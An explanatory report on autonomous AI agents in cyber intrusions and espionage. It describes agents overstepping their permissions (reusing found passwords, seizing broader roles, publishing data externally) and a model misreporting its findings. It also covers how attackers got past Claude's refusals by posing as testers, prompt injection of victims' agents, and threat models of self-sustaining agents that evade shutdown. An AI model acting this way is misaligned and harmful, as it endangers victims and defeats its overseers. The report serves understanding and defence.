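# Autonomous AI in cyber operations without human oversight: unauthorised access, espionage and the limits proposed

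## What does it mean for an AI to run a cyber operation on its own?

A cyber operation is an effort to get into a computer system and read, take, change or damage what is in it. For decades people did this work by hand, using programs to speed up some tasks. AI agents can now do much or all of it. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps towards a goal. An operation is autonomous when no person chooses or approves the individual steps, though a person may still have picked the target and started the agent. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) dates the first documented autonomous attack to September 2025, when attackers used Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, to break into several networks at once.

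Most operations that cause concern involve unauthorised access, which means entering or using a computer system or data without permission, or beyond the permission given.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists take much of their vocabulary from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US research organisation MITRE maintains. Its two main layers are tactics, which are an attacker's short-term goals, and techniques, which are the means of reaching them (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). The catalogue went public in 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 227 techniques under 15 tactics in the section on ordinary organisations' networks. A reader needs only a handful of the tactics to follow most cases, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes short definitions of them.

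Tarnbrook Pumps, an invented company with 300 staff, designs pumps for water utilities. It runs a website, a portal where customers check their orders, an email system, a few hundred laptops and a file server that holds the design drawings an attacker wants.

The work starts with reconnaissance, which means gathering information to plan the operation. The intruder finds out what software the portal runs on, who works in the IT department and what the company's email addresses look like. Much of this information is public, and gathering it looks like ordinary browsing to Tarnbrook.

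The next step is initial access, the first foothold inside. One way in is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or a sequence of actions that uses the flaw. If the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw, or has not yet fixed it, it is called a zero-day, and Tarnbrook can do little about it directly. Often an intruder does not need a flaw that rare, because the maker has released a fix and nobody at the company has installed it. The other common way in is a credential, a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system. An intruder might get one by sending an employee a convincing fake email, which is called phishing. Real credentials also make an intruder harder to detect, as CISA points out, because the login is valid.

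Suppose the intruder gets in through the order portal. The account that runs the portal can read orders and little else, so the next task is privilege escalation, gaining higher-level permissions, ideally those of an administrator. At Tarnbrook, a technician once left an administrator's password in a settings file, and the intruder finds it. With that password, the intruder can explore the internal network (discovery) and move from the portal to other machines (lateral movement) until finding the file server.

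The last stage is exfiltration, or getting the data out. The intruder gathers the drawings, compresses and encrypts them, and sends them to an outside machine. Other work continues throughout the operation. Persistence means keeping access after restarts and password changes. Command and control is the channel through which the intruder directs the machines already taken, usually using malware, which is software written to act against the owner of the computer it runs on. Intruders also try to avoid notice, a tactic that MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April split into hiding and disabling defences.

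Real intrusions are messier than this. Intruders skip stages, go back, or enter with a stolen administrator's password and need no escalation at all.

### Espionage, theft and disruption

It can be hard to tell what sort of intruder Tarnbrook has until the final stage. A rival manufacturer or a foreign intelligence service would be engaged in cyber espionage, which is secretly taking information from computer systems for political, military or commercial advantage. A spy wants Tarnbrook never to find out, and may stay for months to collect each new drawing. A thief wants money, and might sell customers' payment details or threaten to publish the drawings unless the company pays. Making that threat means revealing the break-in. Another kind of intruder wants to disrupt the systems themselves, for example by wiping the order database or quietly altering it so that the wrong parts go out.

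An attack's visible aim can differ from its real one. CISA notes that attackers sometimes do damage to hide a theft of information. The first victim may also not be the final target. For example, drawings of a utility's pumps, stolen elsewhere, would be useful to someone planning to sabotage the utility.

### The same actions, with permission

Tarnbrook might also pay a security firm to do all of this. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weak points before somebody else does. Strom and colleagues describe two related exercises. A red team tries to reach an end objective, such as the drawings, without being detected, to show the owner what damage a breach would do. Adversary emulation copies the known habits of a particular group of attackers, so that defenders can check whether they would catch that group.

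Testers and criminals may type the same commands, and they use some of the same software. The agent in the September 2025 attack worked with open-source penetration-testing tools, according to Dotterrer and colleagues. The difference is that testers have permission, normally an agreement about which systems they may touch, when, and how far they may go. A tester who follows a link from Tarnbrook's portal into the systems of its payroll supplier is outside that agreement, and any access from then on is unauthorised, though the exact legal boundary varies from country to country.

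A command does not show whether the person running it has permission. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a small Windows program that displays a computer's network settings. Staff run it to fix a faulty connection, and intruders run it to learn where they are on the network. An alarm on every use would give defenders too many false alerts. Logins with valid accounts and requests to an AI model pose the same problem. A customer who asks a model for help in attacking Tarnbrook's portal may be a hired tester or may only claim to be one.

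### How an agent works

A chatbot that only answers questions can advise an intruder, but the intruder still has to do the work. An agent can do it, and the mechanism that makes this possible is fairly simple. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

1. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt: standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
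2. The model reads the prompt and produces text. The text is either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a certain command.
3. If it is a request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request in it.

One instruction from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each call adds text to the prompt, and a model can only take in a limited amount at once, so the harness periodically replaces the history with a condensed version and continues.

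The feedback in step 3 separates an agent from a script. Suppose someone uses the loop to attack Tarnbrook. The model requests a list of the company's public machines and receives it. It then requests a closer look at the portal, followed by an attempt to exploit a known flaw, which fails with an error message. A script would stop there or continue regardless. The agent's next prompt includes the error, and its next request takes account of it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* draws the same distinction more generally, between workflows, in which models and tools follow paths that a programmer fixed in advance, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and choice of tools.

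Programs that attack without supervision predate language models. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which competing programs found software flaws, patched them in their own systems and exploited them in their rivals', all without human help. But Dotterrer and colleagues point out that these programs handled only preset file formats and types of flaw, and that their methods did not carry over to the varied software and networks used outside the competition. Language models can handle more of that variety.

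The model only produces text, and the harness carries out the actions. The harness is therefore a natural place to log actions, request approval or apply a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine what a program or agent can reach. Such limits can be partial. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers the command tool that comes with the product, while tools that a user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

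### Who is watching

Human oversight is a person's ability to see what an agent is doing and to approve, correct or stop it in time. Degrees of oversight are usually described by a person's position relative to a "loop", meaning a decision process. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the idea in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Government officials later used it to explain national security policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US military speaks of a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" where operators can monitor and halt an engagement, and "out of the loop" where the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention.

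Tarnbrook's intruder could work in any of these ways. With a person in the loop, the agent proposes trying an exploit on the portal, then waits for the intruder to read the proposal and press a key to approve it. It asks again before using the administrator's password and before copying the drawings. The operation moves only as fast as the intruder can read the proposals, and the intruder can call it off at every step.

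An intruder who is "on the loop" lets the agent act without asking, but follows a log of its actions and intervenes if, for example, it heads for a server where it is likely to trip an alarm. This works only if the intruder notices in time, and a command can take effect in under a second.

When the human is out of the loop, the intruder gives the agent a goal and leaves it to run overnight without supervision. By morning, the agent may have saved the drawings to a folder. It may also have found a shared account and used it to break into the network of one of Tarnbrook's customers, which nobody had asked it to do.

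These categories are hard to apply consistently. DiNapoli argues that a person's place depends on how one defines the loop. In the example of adaptive cruise control, the driver is in the loop if it covers driving the car, but on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, has counted a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. Accounts of cyberattacks are also inconsistent. In a single sentence, Dotterrer and colleagues call the September 2025 attack "fully automated" and report "limited human intervention" in it. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from 2026, repeats an earlier judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which is hard to reconcile with that attack unless "fully" is defined very strictly. Asking who chose the individual steps removes only some of the confusion,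 because a step can be anything from one command to a whole night's work.

Autonomy also depends more on how a model is set up than on the model itself, so the same model could fall at several levels on either of the following scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, and defines five levels by the role left to the user. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the scale for self-driving cars to security work, with six levels that run from no tools to a system that handles every task without a person.

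DiNapoli also complains that the labels set no minimum quality for the human's involvement. Some evidence now suggests that this involvement can be poor. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve individual actions, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are surely harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

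Anthropic was making the case for that checker, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, so I would not rely on the exact figures. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it fits what users do when they can choose. In Anthropic usage data reported by The Decoder in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users had moved from approving actions to watching the agent, and they interrupted it more often, at about 9% of steps against 5%. People do seem to look harder at larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, against 3% of single actions.

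### Three ways an agent comes to intrude

Tarnbrook's intruder deliberately used an agent to attack the company, just as the attackers of September 2025 used Claude against their targets. An agent can also get into a system without any attacker operating it.

Tarnbrook may have an agent of its own, which sorts customers' fault reports and has access to the file server. An attacker could send in a report with a hidden instruction to forward the drawings to an outside address. This is called prompt injection, where an agent follows instructions planted in the material it reads. The attacker doesn't need to break into the portal or find a password, because the agent already has the credentials. The success rate of such attacks varies a good deal between products. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running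 with the automated checker, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the comparable safeguard in Codex and 19.03% with that safeguard off. Anthropic paid for this comparison with its competitor, and OpenAI had released a new version of its safeguard by the time the results came out.

An agent can also exceed its authority during an ordinary task, without an attacker's involvement. A Tarnbrook engineer asks for a summary of pump failures. One file is locked, so the agent uses the technician's forgotten password, which it has come across. Anthropic describes similar behaviour by agents its own staff used. One, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, tried to use a role with full control of the account. Another tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. An automated checker stopped both. In July 2026, OpenAI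 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and nothing stopped them.

Human oversight means something different in each of these situations. When an attacker directs the agent, the attacker also approves its steps, so this oversight may slow the intrusion but doesn't protect Tarnbrook. The company has to rely on its own defenders, or on the model's supplier noticing how the attacker is using it. When the agent belongs to Tarnbrook, the person approving its steps has good reason to refuse a dangerous one, but will catch it only if they are still reading the requests.

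## How does removing the human change what an intrusion can do?

A human intruder who approves every step of an attack slows it down and can attend to only one or two attacks at a time. Handing the steps to an AI agent relaxes those limits and several others. Evidence from real attacks supports some of these effects, such as lower cost, but the case for others still rests mostly on reasoning.

### Speed, copies and persistence

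Defenders count on having time between the steps of an intrusion. Suppose an alarm about an odd login reaches a technician at Tarnbrook, the invented pump company, after ten minutes. The technician needs another half hour to find out whose account it is and get permission to disable it. A human intruder on an unfamiliar network may well spend that long looking around. An agent can read the output of one command and issue the next within seconds, so it could be copying the drawings before the technician disables the account.

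AI may save attackers the most time in preparation. The Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in the column *AI & LAW*, describes a case that Google disclosed in September 2026, in which an attacker who had got into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. Fortune's commentary *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has already started* (2026) predicts that attacks which once took weeks will take hours. The final actions were often fast without AI. When thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, a script moved 233 million units of one currency out of the company's wallets in four minutes.

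Skilled people are also scarce. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites work by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, on Russian cyber operations in Ukraine. Within weeks of the invasion, the operators had used up their technical resources and fell back on much cruder methods. An attacker with a capable agent can start more copies for the price of the computing, and so can target every pump maker in the country at once instead of choosing between Tarnbrook and its competitors.

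Running many copies of an agent could also help attackers keep their access after the break-in. A human team with access to 200 networks cannot keep track of all of them, and loses some whenever a company changes its passwords or replaces a server. An agent assigned to each network could notice the change and look for another way in. Ordinary malware follows fixed instructions and tends to stop working once defenders recognise it, whereas an agent can try another method. According to Just Security, Google's threat researchers have already seen early versions of malware that uses AI to make decisions on the victim's machine, though this is some way short of an agent that maintains its own access for months.

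### Success rates and cost

An agent does not have to be reliable to be useful to an attacker. Suppose an operation has 30 steps, the agent has a 95% chance of completing each one, and any failure ends the operation. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 30 succeed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

Now let the agent repeat a failed step once, again with an independent 95% chance. A step fails only if both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The whole operation then succeeds with a probability of 0.9975³⁰, or about 93%. Over 30 steps, small differences in reliability add up:

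| Success per try | Whole operation, no retries | Whole operation, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% | 93% |
| 99% | 74% | 99.7% |

An attacker cares about the cost per success. If a run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, the attacker needs 1/*s* runs on average, so the expected cost per success is *c*/*s*. At a hypothetical price of $20 a run, the agent without retries costs about $93 per success. If retries raise the price to $25 a run, the cost per success falls to about $27 because more runs succeed.

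An attack is worth making when the expected gain exceeds its cost, so lower costs make less valuable targets worth attacking. The clearest evidence comes from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. BeInCrypto's *AI Is 2x Better at Exploiting Smart Contract Flaws Than Catching Them* reports that Binance's research arm puts the cost of AI-powered exploits at about $1.22 per contract and expects it to fall by 22% every two months. At that rate, it would be about 27 cents after a year.

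The cost per theft depends on both the cost per contract and how often attempts succeed. If one attempt costs $1.22 and one in a thousand works, each theft costs $1,220. A contract holding $300 would be worth attacking if more than about one attempt in 246 succeeded. This fits DL News' *Crypto hack with AI stand to make millions of dollars*, which describes how hackers who used to save their time for valuable targets now search code from which they could steal only a few hundred dollars.

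Thefts that exploit old code have also risen. The security firm CertiK counted 73 incidents in the first half of 2026 that exploited code in use for at least a year, compared with 45 in all of 2025, according to figures reposted by LCX. CertiK's investigator Natalie Newson considers this circumstantial evidence that attackers are using AI, but says it is difficult to prove whether an attacker used AI to find a flaw.

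The arithmetic is weakest where it assumes that runs are independent. Ten independent runs at 21% each would give a 91% chance of at least one success. But suppose only 21% of companies have a flaw the agent can exploit. A run against a random company still succeeds 21% of the time, but ten runs against Tarnbrook are no more likely to succeed than one. Copies of the same model also have the same blind spots, so a retry often fails for the same reason as the first try. A failure can also make the next attempt harder, for example when repeated wrong passwords lock an account.

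Errors also carry forward, since an agent that misreads the network early on will plan its later steps around the mistake. But an agent that finds one route blocked can often look for another, so treating every failure as fatal underestimates the agent. Attempts that take few resources probably help a thief who will take anybody's money more than a spy who needs one particular company's drawings.

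### Reluctance and human error

A human operator ordered to shut down a hospital's computers might refuse, stall or warn somebody, and anyone who knows about an operation might leak it. An attacker who replaces most of a team with AI agents has fewer people to persuade and trust. Developers train commercial models to refuse to help with attacks, which restores some of that safeguard, but that training did not stop the group that used Claude in September 2025.

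People also get tired or bored, and then mistype a command or log in from a connection that investigators can trace to them. Agents do not get tired, though they make other kinds of mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured how much either change helps an attacker.

Human reluctance can also help the attacker. Just Security points out that decades of cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because the people in charge could pause, redirect or abort them. Without those people, an operation that starts to go wrong may continue.

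### Sorting stolen data

A spy who copies a whole file server still has to find what matters in it. Suppose Tarnbrook's server holds two million documents. An analyst who spends a minute on each, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 17 years. A hundred copies of an AI agent, each taking five seconds per document, would need about 28 hours. The agents will misjudge some documents, but such errors matter less in espionage than in accounting.

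Large, untidy collections of personal data are more worthwhile to steal when an AI agent can search them. In the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, Chinese intelligence took the security clearance files of millions of government employees and contractors. An agent could search such files for everyone with debts, or match them against records from another theft.

An AI could also sort the data before any of it leaves the victim's network. Just Security describes small AI models on the victim's own machines acting as "forward-deployed analysts", which would read files there and send out only the most valuable. Tarnbrook would be much less likely to notice forty documents leaving its network than two million.

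### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Ee, Rosen and colleagues consider what happens when one system has all these advantages. They use the term HACCA for an AI system that can run a whole cyber campaign without supervision, at the level of a leading criminal group or a state's hackers. To qualify, a system must at least be able to carry out an operation that would otherwise take about ten experienced hackers several months and up to $1 million. This threshold is loose, since the Just Security article based on the report gives it as tens of hackers and at least $1 million.

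A HACCA needs the offensive skill to get into well-defended networks and stay there. It also needs a set of operational capabilities, which have more to do with keeping the agent itself running:

- setting up and maintaining the computers, networks and software it runs on
- coordinating many copies of itself
- acquiring computing power and money
- avoiding detection and shutdown
- adapting to new defences and improving its own tools.

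An attacker could do some of this work for the agent, but each time they step in, investigators get another chance to identify them. The attacker may therefore give even an agent under orders a good deal of independence.

An agent without an owner's support would have to earn or steal the money and computing power it needs to run. Ee and colleagues discuss fraud, the takeover of cloud computing accounts, and cryptojacking, the secret use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. All of these give victims a reason to investigate, for example when a company receives a huge bill for computing it never ordered. An agent that relied on these methods would have to find new sources faster than its victims cut off the old ones.

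Ee and colleagues extend trends in test results and arrive at 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when HACCAs will become feasible. They call the extrapolation naive, and it depends on tests being a good proxy for real operations. Results from later in 2026, discussed below, make 2030 look rather late.

Ee and colleagues also describe two risks that they consider unlikely but potentially catastrophic. One is that a cyber operation sets off a nuclear crisis. An agent sent to spy on a rival's military network might spread into the systems that control nuclear weapons, or merely seem to be heading for them. The rival could mistake this for preparation for a strike and have very little time to check. Ee and colleagues expect states to remain wary of escalation, but they worry that HACCAs would make operations against military systems more frequent and would fail in ways that are less well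 understood than the failures of older tools.

The other risk is a lasting loss of control over a HACCA. This might happen because its goals drift from its operators' goals, because an adversary takes it over, or because many agents interact in ways nobody predicted. Stuxnet, an older piece of malware aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, spread beyond its intended targets to computers in several other countries. It could not look for new resources or change its methods to avoid removal, but a HACCA might do both.

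Ee and colleagues do not expect this from early HACCAs, since a rogue agent would have to support itself, stick to its own objectives and withstand everyone trying to shut it down. That seems right, and evaluators can watch for warning signs by testing many of the operational capabilities separately, long before any one system has them all. There would be no comparable warning of the nuclear scenario, because it could begin with an agent that has only modest abilities and a badly chosen target.

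### Hijacking the victim's own agent

Some attackers may not need to supply an agent, because they can use prompt injection to direct one the victim already runs. This works because the agent's software puts each email, web page or file into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model has to work out from the text which parts to obey. Training makes models better at this, but it doesn't firmly separate instructions from material the agent is only meant to read.

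The damage from a hidden instruction, such as the one in Tarnbrook's fault report, depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only write summaries will produce a bad summary, but one that can search company files, send email and operate the payment system in effect gives the attacker an employee's access. Lee points out that checking who has logged in does not help, because the account is valid and only the task is wrong. A person reading the outgoing email would probably notice the drawings, but an autonomous system sends it without human review.

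An attacker can also hijack an agent through its user, because whoever controls an engineer's computer can usually direct the engineer's AI tools. This seems to have happened at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, which lost $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Binance's own account of the theft. In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and transfer its cryptocurrency, clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered program. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September a recruiter for a fictitious company interviewed a second engineer, who then downloaded an "assignment" containing malware. On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer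 to reach an internal AI tool, through which they got into the computers of the first engineer and a third. Nine days later they used their access to the third engineer's computer, together with credentials stolen from the first, to start transferring cryptocurrency.

Binance received an alert about the large transfers and moved to suspend withdrawals. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the last unauthorised transfer still came nearly four hours after the first, partly because staff had to devise new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations. The FBI and the US Secret Service blame a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies involvement.

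Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The poisoned download, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permission were all familiar methods, and in his view none of them required a model. Segal adds that people have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI, but far less time asking what they can do with their victims' AI.

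The argument fits well with what Binance has disclosed, although the attackers may still have used a model for steps that did not require one. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, wonders whether they used AI to fabricate the personal photos and videos that won the engineer's trust, but has no evidence that they did. Lee, writing the day before Binance published its findings, thought the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools, mainly because the target was so well protected. Binance does not mention such tools in its account.

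Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods but does not explain what the tool did on 20 October or how many steps it took by itself. The published account also does not mention prompt injection. The theft is good evidence that an AI tool can pass its access on to an intruder, but weak evidence about autonomous attacks, because people seem to have directed this attack for five months.

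### What still limits an autonomous attack

Speed and repetition make an intrusion easier to detect. Each failed attempt can leave an entry in a log, and a hundred copies leave far more entries than one careful person. The retries that in theory raise the success rate from 21% to 93% may also alert the technician. A thief who needs only a few minutes might accept this risk, but a spy who hopes to stay for a year can't. The company that runs a commercial model can also detect attackers who rent it, as Anthropic did with the September 2025 campaign.

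The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published early in the year, found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help. According to TechInformed's summary, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and could not recover from simple errors unless a person stepped in. The report also stated that nobody had yet reported an attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish.

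An AI system can do well on single tasks and still be likely to fail at a long intrusion. In the August 2025 final of a DARPA competition, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software (about 86%). If each step of a 30-step intrusion succeeded at that rate, without retries, the whole operation would succeed only about once in a hundred attempts. This calculation is only illustrative, because finding a planted flaw is not the same as completing a step in an intrusion.

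Models were already improving quickly when the safety report came out. The security firm Irregular found that leading models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60% by late autumn. Later results have made the report's main finding out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and in December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. Agents may still lose track or run pointless commands, but these failures no longer rule out a long attack. The doubts about stealth are harder to dismiss, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

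Other obstacles lie outside hacking. The Binance thieves took $6.3 billion in a few hours, and the companies that issue the stolen currencies froze about $2.85 billion of it. North Korea can use the rest only after someone converts it into money it can spend. The thieves have made thousands of transfers to hide its origin, and *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes these transfers as seemingly automated. Even with automation, the thieves still need a broker willing to exchange the coins for cash. Ari Redbord of the analysis firm TRM Labs expects the laundering to take months or even years, according to *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (AsiaOne, 2026).

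Redbord also notes that the thieves need only a fraction of the money to make the operation worthwhile, since the total is about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual output. The obstacle is even smaller for espionage, because an intruder can use a stolen pump drawing without laundering it.

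## How much of their work have human attackers handed to AI?

In the attacks that investigators know best, people chose the targets and approved a few large decisions, while AI agents did most of the other work. By November 2026, Google had found a system that apparently ran without any human approval. Most of what outsiders know comes from AI developers, who can read what attackers type into their models, and from security teams and government agencies, who often have only the traces left on a victim's network.

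### The espionage campaign of September 2025

A September 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude still gives the clearest view of how attackers divided the work between people and AI. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

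An operator began by entering a target. A program the group had built then split the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Claude had been trained to refuse such work, but it complied because the operators posed as security testers and each task looked legitimate by itself.

Claude mapped the targets' networks, found flaws, wrote exploits and collected credentials. It worked out which systems each credential opened and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept notes so an operation could resume after a break or pass to another operator. People were uninvolved for hours at a time, but stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scanning to exploitation, to authorise the use of stolen credentials on other machines, and to decide which data to take and keep.

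Anthropic estimates that its model Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but does not explain how it turned these into a percentage. Two of its examples allow a rough check. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes approving what to keep. The human share of the time was therefore between about 1% and 14% in both examples. Neither measure shows how much control the operator had, because the operator could have stopped the attack by refusing approval.

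The operators also had to check Claude's results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors also make the 80 to 90% figure harder to interpret, since some of the automated work was useless and Anthropic does not estimate how long people spent checking it.

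AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* quotes outside experts who were impressed but had reservations. Jeff Sims of the security company Infoblox noted that humans still made the key decisions, but expected machines to take these over soon. Sevan Hayrapet of 0labs thought that a well-resourced, state-backed group had gained little, and that the real benefit would come when weaker groups could do the same.

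### Complaints about missing evidence

Other security researchers objected that they could not check Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised the lack of indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that organisations can use to search their networks for the same intruder. Anthropic also named no victims and did not explain why it attributed the group to the Chinese state.

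Some of these gaps have ordinary explanations, since victims rarely want publicity and attackers can quickly change the addresses they work from. But nobody outside Anthropic, its partners and the victims could confirm the number of break-ins or how the work was divided between humans and AI, the two facts that made the case important.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the complaint directly, though it has since released more information. In June 2026 its researchers described the attackers' set-up in somewhat more detail, including the kind of machine that ran Claude Code. The company's next large report on misuse, in September 2026, did include indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage operation. It also cited an earlier Microsoft report on one of that group's methods, which gives outsiders a second source to compare. There is still no comparable public evidence for the 2025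 campaign.

### What most attackers asked for

Few attackers were using AI in this way at the time. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted what each account had done with Claude into the techniques of the ATT&CK catalogue. Of the 832 account holders, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement.

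So most attackers used the model to prepare, then worked inside the network themselves or with other tools. They may also have used another company's model for the later stages, and Anthropic would not see that use.

The balance was shifting towards AI, however. Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period, and 56% in the second. The rating adds scores for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage, so it measures autonomy only indirectly. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably leaves out many attackers who asked for little. Attackers' requests changed in the same direction, but less. Searches for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while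 tool development fell by 12%.

The 2025 espionage campaign received the highest risk score, 100, although it used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that Anthropic rated as low risk. The median account used 16. The campaign stood out because the program around Claude joined the techniques into one operation. An attacker who could build or download a similar program could therefore move to this kind of operation without learning many new techniques.

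### From writing exploits to running attacks

In May 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report by Google's threat intelligence group, described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals working together planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

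Google inferred the AI's role from the script, which was full of tutorial-style explanations, followed the tidy format of a textbook, and included an invented severity score for the flaw. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google's argument that a model found it is based on the type of flaw, a contradiction in the program's logic, which conventional scanners tend to miss and language models are good at spotting. In either case, people planned the operation and would have launched it, so AI did the work of a skilled developer rather than an operator.

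The same report describes malware that made some decisions without human input. PROMPTSPY, a program for Android phones, sent a description of the screen to one of Google's Gemini models and carried out the taps and swipes the model returned. It used these gestures to keep itself running on the phone, although Google thinks its makers designed it for other tasks too. Its autonomy was narrow, since the model only chose gestures on one device.

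Agents did more of the work in the Japanese case. According to Google, a group with suspected links to China used two tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a well-known East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike switched between scanning tools on its own and kept a running record of the target's systems, while Strix searched for vulnerabilities and tested whether they were real. People evidently chose the two targets, and Google describes little human oversight after that. But Google reports only reconnaissance and testing, not a break-in, so the case shows less than the 2025 campaign about what agents can do once they are inside a target's systems.

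Hexstrike and Strix are what security specialists call agentic offensive frameworks, ready-made packages that connect a model to hacking tools and manage its work over many steps. The spies of 2025 had to build such a program themselves, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that PentAGI, a public framework, now provides much of the same functionality to anyone who downloads it.

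A toolkit can greatly improve a model's performance. In tests that AI Risk Explorer describes, language models using a toolkit called Incalmo fully took over five of ten simulated networks and partly took over four more. Without it, they failed almost completely. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones probably depend less on such tools.

By autumn 2026 attackers were using AI throughout an operation. One example is the six-hour theft of credentials that Google disclosed in September, but the attacker already had access, so the case offers little evidence about AI's role in gaining initial access. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described recent "highly-automated intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks.

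### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026 Google announced that it had found attackers who automated the work from finding a flaw to exploiting it, "without a human in the loop for the first time". It named their system exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes several agents that watch widely used software for security updates. They run on a mix of leading commercial models and models on the attackers' own machines. When an update appears, the agents compare the code before and after, infer which flaw the update fixes, write an exploit and run it.

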